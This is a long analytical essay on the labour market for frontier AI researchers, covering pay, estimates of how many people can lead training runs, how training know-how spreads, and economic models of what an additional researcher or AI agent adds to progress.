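Researchers who change employers know the results of experiments that their new employer has not run. If a rival has spent $300 million finding out that three approaches fail, a recruit from that rival could save the new employer a similar amount by steering colleagues away from them, even without revealing details or having designed any of the experiments. Dozens of the recruit's former colleagues may know the same things. A high price for this knowledge is a sign that the rival's experiments were expensive, and the knowledge loses value as methods change.

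Some recruits are valuable because others will follow them. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, and Euronews attributes much of her value to her ability to attract many leading researchers. Waldinger's study of German universities also found that stars attracted other good scientists. An employer will pay for this ability, but it is only partly a contribution to research, because most of the followers would have worked on AI elsewhere.

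Many of the best-paid people also manage teams. Someone who makes a hundred people 5% more productive adds as much output as five more people would, perhaps without proposing any new method. Euronews credits Wang with understanding how to organise data, infrastructure and testing, and contrasts him with academic researchers. The Scale deal is therefore weak evidence about the value of ideas, although it is the largest confirmed payment in the table.

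Hiring can also reassure investors. A company has a reason to pay a researcher more than their work is worth if it fears a fall in its share price like Alphabet's in June 2026, or hopes a famous name will help it raise money.

### Bidding above social value

Companies may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion a year, and a researcher would shift 0.1% of it to whichever company hires them. That company gains $100 million, and the other loses the same amount. Each company should then be willing to pay up to $200 million for a year's work, because that is the difference in its revenue between hiring the researcher and losing them to the other company. The companies' combined revenue would be the same if neither hired the researcher.

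Epoch AI expects this kind of bidding to be especially intense if companies believe they are racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars. It compares these companies to high-frequency traders who spend heavily to trade slightly sooner than others, with almost no benefit to society. The comparison is a little unfair to researchers, because an improvement that mainly takes customers from a competitor can still give those customers a better model, and there is some value in getting a useful technology a month sooner.

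Pay can also be far below the value of a person's work to society. Google published the transformer, so it captured only a fraction of what the idea was worth, and it had no reason to pay the eight inventors for the benefits that went to everyone else. As companies publish less, they keep more of the benefit, so salaries could rise even if the ideas were no better than before.

OpenAI's response to Meta's recruiting shows how quickly competition can change pay, even when people's work stays the same. After more than 20 employees had left for Meta, OpenAI gave one-time retention bonuses in August 2025, some worth millions of dollars, according to Jacobs.

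Employers may be wrong about how much researchers matter, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Auctions make overpayment more likely, because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million to each of five companies, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of $40 million. If each company bids up to its estimate, the price will stop at the second-highest estimate, which averages about $120 million. Experienced bidders allow for this, but a company gets little feedback on its hiring because it never sees how its models would have turned out without a particular person.

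Buyers can also underestimate what researchers are worth. Google reportedly paid at most $650 million for DeepMind, whose researchers went on to produce AlphaGo and AlphaFold. That price now looks low compared with the valuations of laboratories that have no product.

### Meta after its hires

Meta's recruiting in 2025 looks like a test of how much a company can achieve by paying for leading researchers. Before it, many people thought Meta had fallen behind OpenAI. Meta then hired Wang and researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. In April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal, it released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models. Muse Spark was much better than Llama 4, Meta's main model of the previous year, and brought the company close to its leading competitors but not ahead of them. That autumn, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic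 Files Its S-1* that he considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available.

The improvement over Llama 4 may have come partly from the new staff, but Meta was also buying huge amounts of computing power. It reported capital spending of $17.0 billion for the quarter in which it made the Scale deal (Meta, 2025) and $19.4 billion for the next, which together came to about two and a half times the price of the Scale stake. Not all of that went on AI, and some of the chips would not have been ready in time for Muse Spark. Still, with more computing power and another year of published research to draw on, Meta's existing researchers would also have built a better model than Llama 4.

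Meta reorganised its research at the same time, which could have helped or hurt its models. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left a few months after Wang arrived. Antena 3 reported tension between Wang and both LeCun and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. If talented people spent months arguing about who was in charge, the Muse models would be worse than what the same people could build in a settled team. The reorganisation may equally have removed obstacles that had held back Llama 4, in which case better management deserves some of the credit that seems to belong to the recruits.

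The result counts against the strongest version of the concentrated view. If two dozen leading researchers were enough to put a company ahead, Meta should have taken the lead, since it had plenty of chips. OpenAI should also have suffered from losing them. Yet Mowshowitz was impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about a year later, and thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that summer. The researchers who moved may still have been exceptional. OpenAI kept the methods they had helped to develop, as it had after the departures of 2024, while Meta's recruits had to start again with unfamiliar software, data and colleagues.

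## Estimates of how many people can build a frontier model

A company that pays millions of dollars for someone's experience building frontier models must believe that few other people have it. Published estimates of how many people can build one range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, largely because they cover different groups. Some cover people who can lead a large pre-training run. Others include anyone who has worked on one, anyone a company would compete to hire, or anyone talented enough to learn.

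### The published numbers

York, a recruiter in China, says that only about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pre-training. The figure appears without explanation in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a reprint of an article from the technology outlet 36Kr. Another recruiter says in the same article that each big company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. A third says in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Multiplying these two figures gives a similar estimate of 120 to 240 people. But high pay doesn't prove that someone can lead a training run, and recruiters may repeat each other's numbers.

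Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, told TIME in May 2024 that he had hired about 15 people who knew how to train frontier models. He guessed that they were 10% of everyone who did at the time, which implies about 150 people worldwide. The total would be 300 if they were 5%, or 75 if they were 20%. Mensch had done this work himself, but he probably knew far more of the people doing it in London and Paris than in Beijing.

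Press estimates are looser. In May 2025 Reuters asked people involved in recruiting how many researchers belonged to the elite, and their answers, reported in Gulf Times' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, varied very widely. Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that everyone with the expertise would barely fit on the bleachers of a typical high school gym. Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?* gives a second-hand report of a guess by the entrepreneur Naveen Rao. Both tportal and Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe* relay a figure from Euronews, so they count as one estimate.

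Sam Altman's estimate is much higher than the others. He was estimating how many people could find the remaining ideas for superintelligence, whether or not they had trained a large model (Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). The only independent count covers everyone employed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai compiled it from LinkedIn profiles and other public pages (Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

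| Who made the estimate | Number | People included | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | About 200 | People in China who can lead large-scale pre-training | Not stated |
| ByteDance's recruiters, 2024 | A few hundred | Core researchers the company wanted to hire | Internal list |
| Mensch, 2024 | About 150 | People worldwide who knew how to train such models | His own hires and a guess at their share |
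| Reuters' sources, 2025 | A few dozen to about 1,000 | Researchers whose work can make or break a model | Opinions of eight people |
| Rao | A couple of hundred | People worldwide with the expertise to train leading models | Not stated |
| Euronews, 2026 | A few hundred | People who can build the most advanced systems | Unnamed experts |
| Altman, 2025 | Many thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands | People capable of making key discoveries | Personal judgement |
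| Glass.ai | Over 11,000 | All employees of four laboratories | Public profiles and websites |

York and Rao can't both be right about the same skill unless nearly everyone who has it works in China. Many of the people giving these estimates also had an interest in the answer. Recruiters earn more when talent seems scarce, Mensch was raising money on the strength of his team, and Altman, who was losing staff to Meta, had a reason to say others could do their work.

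The estimates are most consistent if several hundred people worldwide can lead a large pre-training run and several thousand have worked on one. DeepSeek alone credited 465 people in research and engineering on V4.1-Flash. The number of leaders need not grow with total staff, since Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports that the most effective companies keep their core language-modelling teams small as they expand.

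### What the know-how consists of

Researchers in China call the knowledge of how to train a model the "recipe". According to Wallstreetcn, it covers the model's size, the data mixture, the training stages and various tricks, and people who have been through the process also remember what failed.

Data mixtures are hard to choose because small trials can be misleading. Suppose a developer has 200 billion tokens of good mathematical text and finds, in trials of a trillion tokens each, that 10% mathematics works best. Each trial uses 100 billion of the mathematical tokens, none more than once. A full run on 15 trillion tokens would need 1.5 trillion tokens of mathematics, so the model would train on each mathematical token 7.5 times on average, which the trials didn't test.

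Other settings have to change with the size of the model. Under one published rule, the learning rate for most of a network is inversely proportional to its width, so a developer who finds the best rate for a small network would divide it by 16 for a network 16 times as wide. The rule doesn't cover every setting, and an experienced person knows which ones to test again, such as those that depend on the length of training.

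Diagnosing an unstable run also takes experience. A sudden jump in the loss can come from a bad batch of text, attention scores that have grown too large, or a faulty chip. The loss curve may look the same in each case, but the engineers would need to skip the text, change the network or replace the server, respectively. Three days spent on the wrong explanation would cost $1.4 million on 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

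The failed experiments that people remember were often expensive. Wallstreetcn estimates that the computation for one complete experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million. *How AI Gets Smart*, from Google's venture-capital arm GV, reports a view from inside DeepMind that the most prized engineers have a rare intuition for what will work at scale. Few people have had the chance to develop it. In 2024, people who had trained models on even 1,000 chips were scarce in China, and investors crowded around one research director who had used more than 4,000.

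### Why papers transmit it poorly

A technical report usually gives the settings that worked but rarely lists the ones that didn't, or explains what the engineers noticed before changing something. A reader can copy the settings but may not know how to adjust them for a different model. Much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

The classic study of tacit knowledge in a large technical project is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that documents and equations were not enough to build nuclear weapons. They concluded that if all design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have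 been uninvented. A country that later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

According to an article by MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

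An American experiment from the 1960s is evidence on the other side. Officials wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory chose three recent PhDs because they knew nothing about weapons. They produced a design that experts considered workable, though nobody asked them to build it. In AI, the equivalent would be a group of good graduate students who could write a sensible plan for a frontier model but had never kept 10,000 chips running.

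The nuclear cases also show how easy it is to mistake a lack of materials for a lack of know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs besides tacit knowledge, including uranium or plutonium, computing power, money and an organisation that can manage a large construction project. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from its spies but did not test its own until 1949, and much of the delay was spent producing plutonium.

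Training know-how is probably easier to pass on than weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and transfer in documents or computer files. Much of a training recipe fits this definition. A data mixture is a list of percentages, and the software that restarts a run after a failure is a set of files. Companies keep these secret, but a competitor who obtained them could use them almost at once. Wallstreetcn reports that some candidates describe their team's methods to rivals in job interviews. Anything they can explain there is explicit knowledge, even if it is secret. The tacit part is knowing when the recipe needs to change, which newcomers probably learn mainly by working with someone who already knows.

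### How it moves between companies

Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that develops the company's main models, in about a year. ChinaTechNews traces the figure to Jiemian News, and Wallstreetcn gives the same figure, probably from the same count. About 30 of them went to Tencent to work on infrastructure, data engineering and visual computing, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. Many of these people had specialised jobs and would not have led a pre-training run, so the figure is not directly comparable to York's 200. The departures show that a competitor can hire people who know many different parts of a recipe at once.

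Wallstreetcn credits one senior recruit from Alibaba with ByteDance's rapid progress on models that handle images and video. It also notes that a core contributor to GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was later listed as an author on Moonshot's Kimi K3 report. Both cases are consistent with the idea that know-how moves with people, but ByteDance also had plenty of chips and other staff and might have caught up without the recruit.

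Companies also guard against losing know-how. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas, so that one could take over if a rival hired all of the other. Someone at another large company described a plan to approach the ten most important people at a competitor and either hire them or help them start their own companies. If both accounts are accurate, ByteDance could lose one of these teams and keep much of its know-how, but its rivals still think a few people are worth targeting.

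Mistral shows how much a small group can do with the experience it brings. About a year after its founding, it had released six language models and spent a little over €25 million, according to Mensch. Training runs have since become far more expensive, so the experience of 15 people would achieve much less now than it did when a competitive model cost tens of millions. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers have failed for years even to get close to the frontier, and that companies near it are struggling too.

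Know-how can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that researchers gossip, and that laboratories with little computing power reconstruct methods from public information. It also describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success prompts others to follow, as happened after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek and Moonshot have lost few core staff, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews, so other companies must have learned from them mainly by reading their detailed reports and examining their models.

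Both companies were founded in 2023, so they are also evidence that newcomers can acquire the know-how quickly. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) describes the alarm over Kimi K3 as the most intense since DeepSeek unsettled financial markets in January 2025. But most companies that tried to catch up attracted far less attention, and these two recruited in China, which already had many people with relevant experience.

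### The four-month lag of open models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A developer can know everything the leader knows and still be behind because it has fewer chips, so the gap doesn't directly measure how long know-how takes to spread.

Ho and colleagues estimate how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls, and Barnett rounds their estimate to a factor of three each year. If every developer's training computation also grew fourfold a year, the leader's effective computation would grow twelvefold a year, or 2.3-fold in four months. A developer with the same methods and 44% of the leader's computation would then be four months behind.

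With a tenth of the computation, the same developer would be 11 months behind. If it were only four months behind, it would have to be about 4.4 times as efficient as the leader. That efficiency might come from better methods, or from training on the leader's outputs. Those outputs reflect the leader's work on data and reinforcement learning, so the developer can copy some of the resulting abilities without learning how to produce them. It could stay four months behind for years and still be unable to take the lead.

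Release dates affect the estimate because they can understate how far behind a developer is. If a closed company tests a model for three months before releasing it, while an open developer releases its own immediately, a four-month lag between releases means the open developer is seven months behind in what it can build. A chip shortage also slows the testing of new methods.

Even a perfect measure of how far open models lag behind the frontier would not show how many people know how to build a frontier model, because a few dozen people at two companies could keep that lag to four months.

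### How many could learn it in a year

Many more people could learn to lead a large run than can lead one now, but they need large runs to learn on. Suppose a dozen Chinese companies each do two such runs a year, and five people on each run learn enough to lead the next one. York's 200 would become 320 after a year, or 440 with twice as many runs. Large runs require chips, so the number of experienced people depends partly on the supply of chips.

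People seem able to enter the field quickly. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Reuters that his team included extraordinarily talented mathematicians drawn in by recent progress, and Gulf Times reports that Anthropic has hired theoretical physicists. Moonshot and DeepSeek give important jobs to young researchers. But general engineering skill may not be enough to lead. ByteDance first put Seed under an engineer who was experienced in search and recommendation systems but had never trained a large language model, then replaced him with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Google's Gemini. Wallstreetcn presents this as proof that the job requires direct experience, though it is one case judged with hindsight.

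Computation can make up for some inexperience. If an expert succeeds on the first attempt and a novice needs three, the novice's two extra runs cost $10 million when each run costs $5 million, but $1 billion when each costs $500 million. As a given capability becomes cheaper to reach, many more people can afford to learn from failed runs. But they will be learning to build models that are no longer at the frontier, and the newest models usually need larger clusters and bring new problems.

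With enough chips, several thousand people could plausibly learn within a year to lead a frontier training run, most of them people who have already worked on one. Altman may be right that hundreds of thousands have the talent, but companies are unlikely to give most of them 10,000 chips to practise on.

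## Models of what one more researcher adds

Several thousand people could perhaps learn to lead a frontier training run. Whether AI would advance much faster if they did depends on the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to join a research effort, who may contribute much more or much less than the average one. Economists and AI forecasters have built simple models of this contribution. Few of the numbers in these models come from data, but the models help to show which facts about ideas, people and chips matter most.

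### Searching for the best idea

Suppose N identical researchers each try one idea, and the values of ideas are random draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α. If the field uses only the best idea, its progress depends on the largest draw. For large N, the expected value of the largest draw is proportional to N^(1/α). Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises this value by 59% when α is 1.5 and by 26% when α is 3.

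A large field is more useful when the values of ideas have a heavy-tailed distribution. If they instead followed a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, going from 100 researchers to 200 would raise the expected value of the best idea only from 138 to 141.

"Research, Patenting, and Technological Change", a 1997 paper by the economist Samuel Kortum, models research as a search of this kind. Researchers draw new techniques at random, and a new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far, so improvements become rarer as the record rises. With α = 1.5, doubling the expected record takes 2.8 times as many draws in total, and with α = 3 it takes eight times as many. A field of constant size would keep making progress, but by a smaller percentage each year.

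Differences between people have the opposite effect. Suppose output per person follows a Pareto distribution and companies hire the best people first. The best n people in a large pool together produce an amount proportional to n^(1−1/α), where α now describes people instead of ideas. The next hire adds 1 − 1/α times the average output of those already there, which is two thirds of the average when α is 3 and one third when α is 1.5.

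We can combine the two effects by supposing that researchers differ only in how many ideas they can try in a year. If α is 3 for people and 1.5 for ideas, doubling the staff multiplies the number of ideas they try by 2^(2/3), or 1.59, because the new people are slower than the existing staff. The expected best idea then improves by a factor of 1.59^(2/3), or 1.36. The next table gives the improvement in the best idea from doubling the staff in this and other cases.

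| Inequality among researchers | Ideas with α = 1.5 | Ideas with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 26% |
| α = 3 | 36% | 17% |
| α = 1.5 | 17% | 8% |

An increase in staff is thus most valuable when ideas are very unequal and people are not.

These figures could be too high, because researchers who read the same papers will try many of the same ideas. They could also be too low, because the field combines many improvements instead of using only the best one, and because companies can't hire the best people first without knowing who the best are. The AI researcher Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that interviews are especially unhelpful in this field because interviewers punish mistakes and miss exceptional strengths. If companies hired at random, the next person would on average be as good as the previous ones.

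### The parallelisation penalty

Economists often write research input as L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. A λ below 1 represents a parallelisation penalty, which arises because people duplicate each other's experiments and spend time coordinating, and because some steps have to wait for others. With λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by 32%, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 2.5.

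In a company with 1,000 researchers and a λ of 0.4, adding one more raises the pace of research by 0.04%, compared with 0.1% if there were no penalty. Over a year, 0.04% amounts to about three and a half hours of progress.

Estimates of λ are very weak. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, considered a company whose researchers already worked 30 times as fast as people do now. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would then triple the pace of progress, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6 times. This implies a λ of 0.32, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.53. They arrived at the guess by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early. They also assumed that a shortage of chips for experiments would already be slowing the company, so their λ is probably lower than it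 would be if the number of chips grew with the staff.

Their later model, the AI Futures model, uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, data support only some of the model's parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Historical data can't easily settle the matter, because the number of researchers grew while ideas were becoming harder to find. Suppose that staff grew by 50% a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. A λ of 0.4 would fit if each 1% gain in efficiency made further percentage gains 0.15% harder to find, but so would a λ of 0.8 if each 1% gain made them 0.3% harder. When staff and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data are enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to the percentage increase in difficulty.

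Equipment matters as well as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 essay, describes a model in which research needs both thinking and physical inputs. The essay sets the exponent on thinking at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. With a λ of 0.4, doubling the staff would then add 21% instead of 32%. AI companies probably spend a much larger share on equipment than most research organisations do. If labour accounted for only 30% of their research costs, doubling the staff would add just 9%.

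### Researchers and scarce chips

The calculation with spending shares assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can. They wrote research input as

(γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computation available for research, L is the amount of research labour and γ is the weight on computation. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips. When it is below 1, researchers and chips are complements, so whichever is scarcer eventually limits progress.

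In theory, companies' reactions to prices reveal σ. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will increase computation per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern in 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and chips strong substitutes. They then replaced the amount of computation with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, since testing an idea on a larger model takes more computation. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

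The two results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier models became much larger. Companies bought far more computation per researcher, which looks like substituting computation for researchers. But an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not respond by substituting researchers for experiments.

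Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and the regression behind the −0.10 uses training computation to explain a quantity calculated from training computation. The baseline estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the baseline is above 1 and 0.89 is below it.

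Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. Muon's success suggests that they sometimes do, while the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests that they can miss a lot. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that a shortage of computation for experiments limits progress, but left it out of its own model.

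For a single human hire, however, σ hardly matters. The next table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to calculate how research input changes when a company that splits its research costs equally between people and chips adds people but no chips. The calculation leaves out the parallelisation penalty.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.50% | +0.50% | +0.49% |
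| Double | 1.47 times | 1.41 times | 1.08 times |
| Tenfold | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.08 times |

If a company has chosen the cheapest mix of people and chips, adding 1% more people gains it about as much per dollar as adding 1% more chips, whatever σ is. The dispute over σ therefore matters mainly for large increases, such as thousands of AI researchers arriving at once. The exception is when σ is exactly zero and the company already has enough people for its chips, in which case one more person adds nothing.

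Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar rule for machines. He divides research into many interdependent tasks, some of which machines can do. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending, but large improvements run into bottlenecks. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and start out as cost-effective as people. If the bottlenecks are moderately strong (Jones's θ = −1), making the machines 100 times as productive would speed up research only 3.3 times. People's share of spending would rise from 50% to 91% because their tasks would now limit progress. An additional person who could do those tasks would be more valuable than before, while one who could only do what machines already do would add very little.

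Researchers' impressions fit the view that chips and people are complements. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answers were that ten times as much computation would make them 1.18 times as fast, and a tenth as much would slow them to 60% of their current pace. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer for ten times the computation was between 1.2 and 2 times. Losing chips seems to change researchers' speed more than gaining them does. But respondents may underestimate how much they would change their plans to use ten times as many chips.

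### How much research taste varies

Research taste matters more when chips are scarce, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problems to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Better choice and interpretation of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and AI 2027's figure of roughly 3 for the gap in taste comes from this estimate.

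These numbers compare whole companies, so they don't measure the value of hiring one excellent researcher. Real companies also already have some researchers at the top level, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that bringing everyone else up to that level would speed a company up only about 2.5 times.

In the AI Futures model, taste is lognormal, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. The top 1% of researchers would then have 2.9% of the total taste, close to the 3.1% that Daniel and Todd calculated for Q, a measure of how physicists differ in the citations their papers receive. It is mildly reassuring that a guess about AI researchers agrees with a measurement of physicists.

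The model's developers drew on a survey of 12 people about how much better the top researchers are. If taste followed a Pareto distribution, one standard deviation would make more difference near the top of the field than near the middle. In the answers for a field of 1,000 researchers, the difference per standard deviation was 1.01 times as large between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The answers therefore fit a lognormal distribution, but 12 opinions are weak evidence about the rarest people.

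How a company uses its best researchers may matter more than how good they are. The AI Futures model averages everyone's research taste. If 1,000 median researchers gain a colleague with 3.7 times their taste, the average rises by 0.27%. But if that colleague decides which experiments all the others run, the company could learn up to 3.7 times as much from the same chips. Real companies are somewhere between these cases, since a research director chooses the main projects but not every experiment.

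One objection to the larger estimates is that taste may vary quite smoothly between researchers. On this view, the superstar effect is enough to explain the high salaries. A team's culture might matter more than the taste of its best member, and adding people with poor taste could slow the team down. Today's best teams might also be hard to beat by much, since everyone has to wait for experiments to run.

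Taste may also depend on experience, which becomes outdated as methods change. If so, a newcomer with plenty of chips could catch up with a famous researcher fairly quickly, and part of what looks like talent is past access to chips.

Nobody has a good way to check these models. In its article on superstar researchers, Epoch AI says it knows of no good measure of researcher quality, because existing tests use small, isolated tasks instead of large projects with vague goals. The most careful attempt to measure agreement about research ideas is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, who asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

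Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would agree 77% of the time on 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored much higher than the other. The researchers could recognise large differences but not small ones. The proposals all came from the same model, so they may have been more alike than proposals by different people. Researchers can also agree and be wrong, and a person with exceptional taste might often disagree with everyone else.

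### The apple-picking model

AI agents are now an alternative to hiring another person. Cunningham and Shetty compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach every apple. An agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−rx − sy) + (1 − h) × e^(−rx)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, r and s are how quickly each finds apples, and h is the share of apples within the agents' reach. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can pick. (Cunningham and Shetty write h as λ, but it has nothing to do with the parallelisation penalty.)

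Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and agents can reach 60 of them and find those five times as fast as people for the same money. If spending is in millions of dollars, we can set r to 1 and s to 5.

| Spending | Apples picked |
|---|---|
| $1 million on people | 63 |
| $2 million on people | 86 |
| $1 million on agents | 60 |
| $2 million on agents | 60 |
| $358,000 on agents and $642,000 on people | 74 |

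Agents bought with the first $1 million pick almost as many apples as people hired with the same money, but spending a second $1 million on agents adds almost none. Two agents can therefore be much less useful than two people, even when one agent is as useful as one person. The last row shows the best way to spend $1 million. With a larger budget, the company should still spend only $358,000 on agents and the rest on people, until a better agent becomes available.

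In the last row, removing the agents would reduce the total by 26 apples, and removing the people would reduce it by 24. Each loss is smaller than the number of apples that group would pick alone, because both groups can pick the low ones. So an agent that produces half of a company's improvements may have added much less than half, if people would have found many of them later.

Forecasters who treat agents as additional researchers usually expect better agents to speed up progress permanently. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead causes a jump in progress, after which further progress depends on people again. Agents could keep improving themselves without people only if each generation's improvements extended the next generation's reach enough to find at least as many new improvements.

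Cunningham and Shetty cite a March 2026 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. From a loose reading of this and similar evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents at the time could improve a well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a professional would in a week, though elsewhere they say a month. Prime Intellect tested stronger agents that August, which still found no fundamentally new method.

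The model leaves out two important ways people and agents help each other. Agents make people faster, for example by writing their code, and a person's discovery can create new, easy improvements for agents to make, such as tuning a newly invented optimiser. Both effects make another person more valuable than the equation implies.

Cunningham and Shetty assume that everyone can find the deepest ideas, but the same equation could describe a company where a few people can and many can't. Hiring more of the second group would help until they had found the easier improvements. Agents can already do some of the work those hires would have done in the speedrun, where each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours.

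### Deciding whether to enter the field

The achievements of famous researchers are a poor guide to what someone entering AI research would add, and so is the average contribution. With 1,000 researchers and a λ of 0.4, the next person adds only 40% as much as the average one, even if they are equally able. Someone who takes an existing job adds still less. If the next candidate would have done the job 90% as well, the new person contributes the other 10%, plus whatever the displaced candidate does elsewhere.

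Most people don't know in advance how good they will be at research. If contributions followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the average would be 1.9 times the median, and about four in five people would be below average. Much of the reason to enter the field would be a small chance of doing extremely well, so it would make sense to try research for a year or two and leave if it went badly. If people differ only as much as the AI Futures model implies, the average is 9% above the median. People then gain less from finding out how good they are, and have more reason to choose a job for its salary, colleagues or subject.

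It can take a long time to find out whether a researcher will succeed. Wei argues that a researcher's success depends on their best five works, and that they can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one important result every few years. This fits the large role of luck in citations. But Wei draws on researchers who did eventually succeed, and many people with the same number of failures never will. Better signs in the first few years might be whether someone's predictions about experiments come true, and whether colleagues change their plans after hearing them.

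When chips are scarce, another researcher who needs thousands of them may only delay somebody else's experiments. That person would probably add more by joining a team with spare chips, or by working on problems that need few, like those solved by rotary embeddings and FlashAttention. Specialising in small, easily tested improvements also becomes riskier as agents get better, because those are the easiest to automate.

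Safety research aims to make AI systems less dangerous rather than more capable. Someone who thinks faster progress leaves too little time to prepare would see the three and a half hours of progress that a capabilities researcher adds each year as a reason against taking the job.

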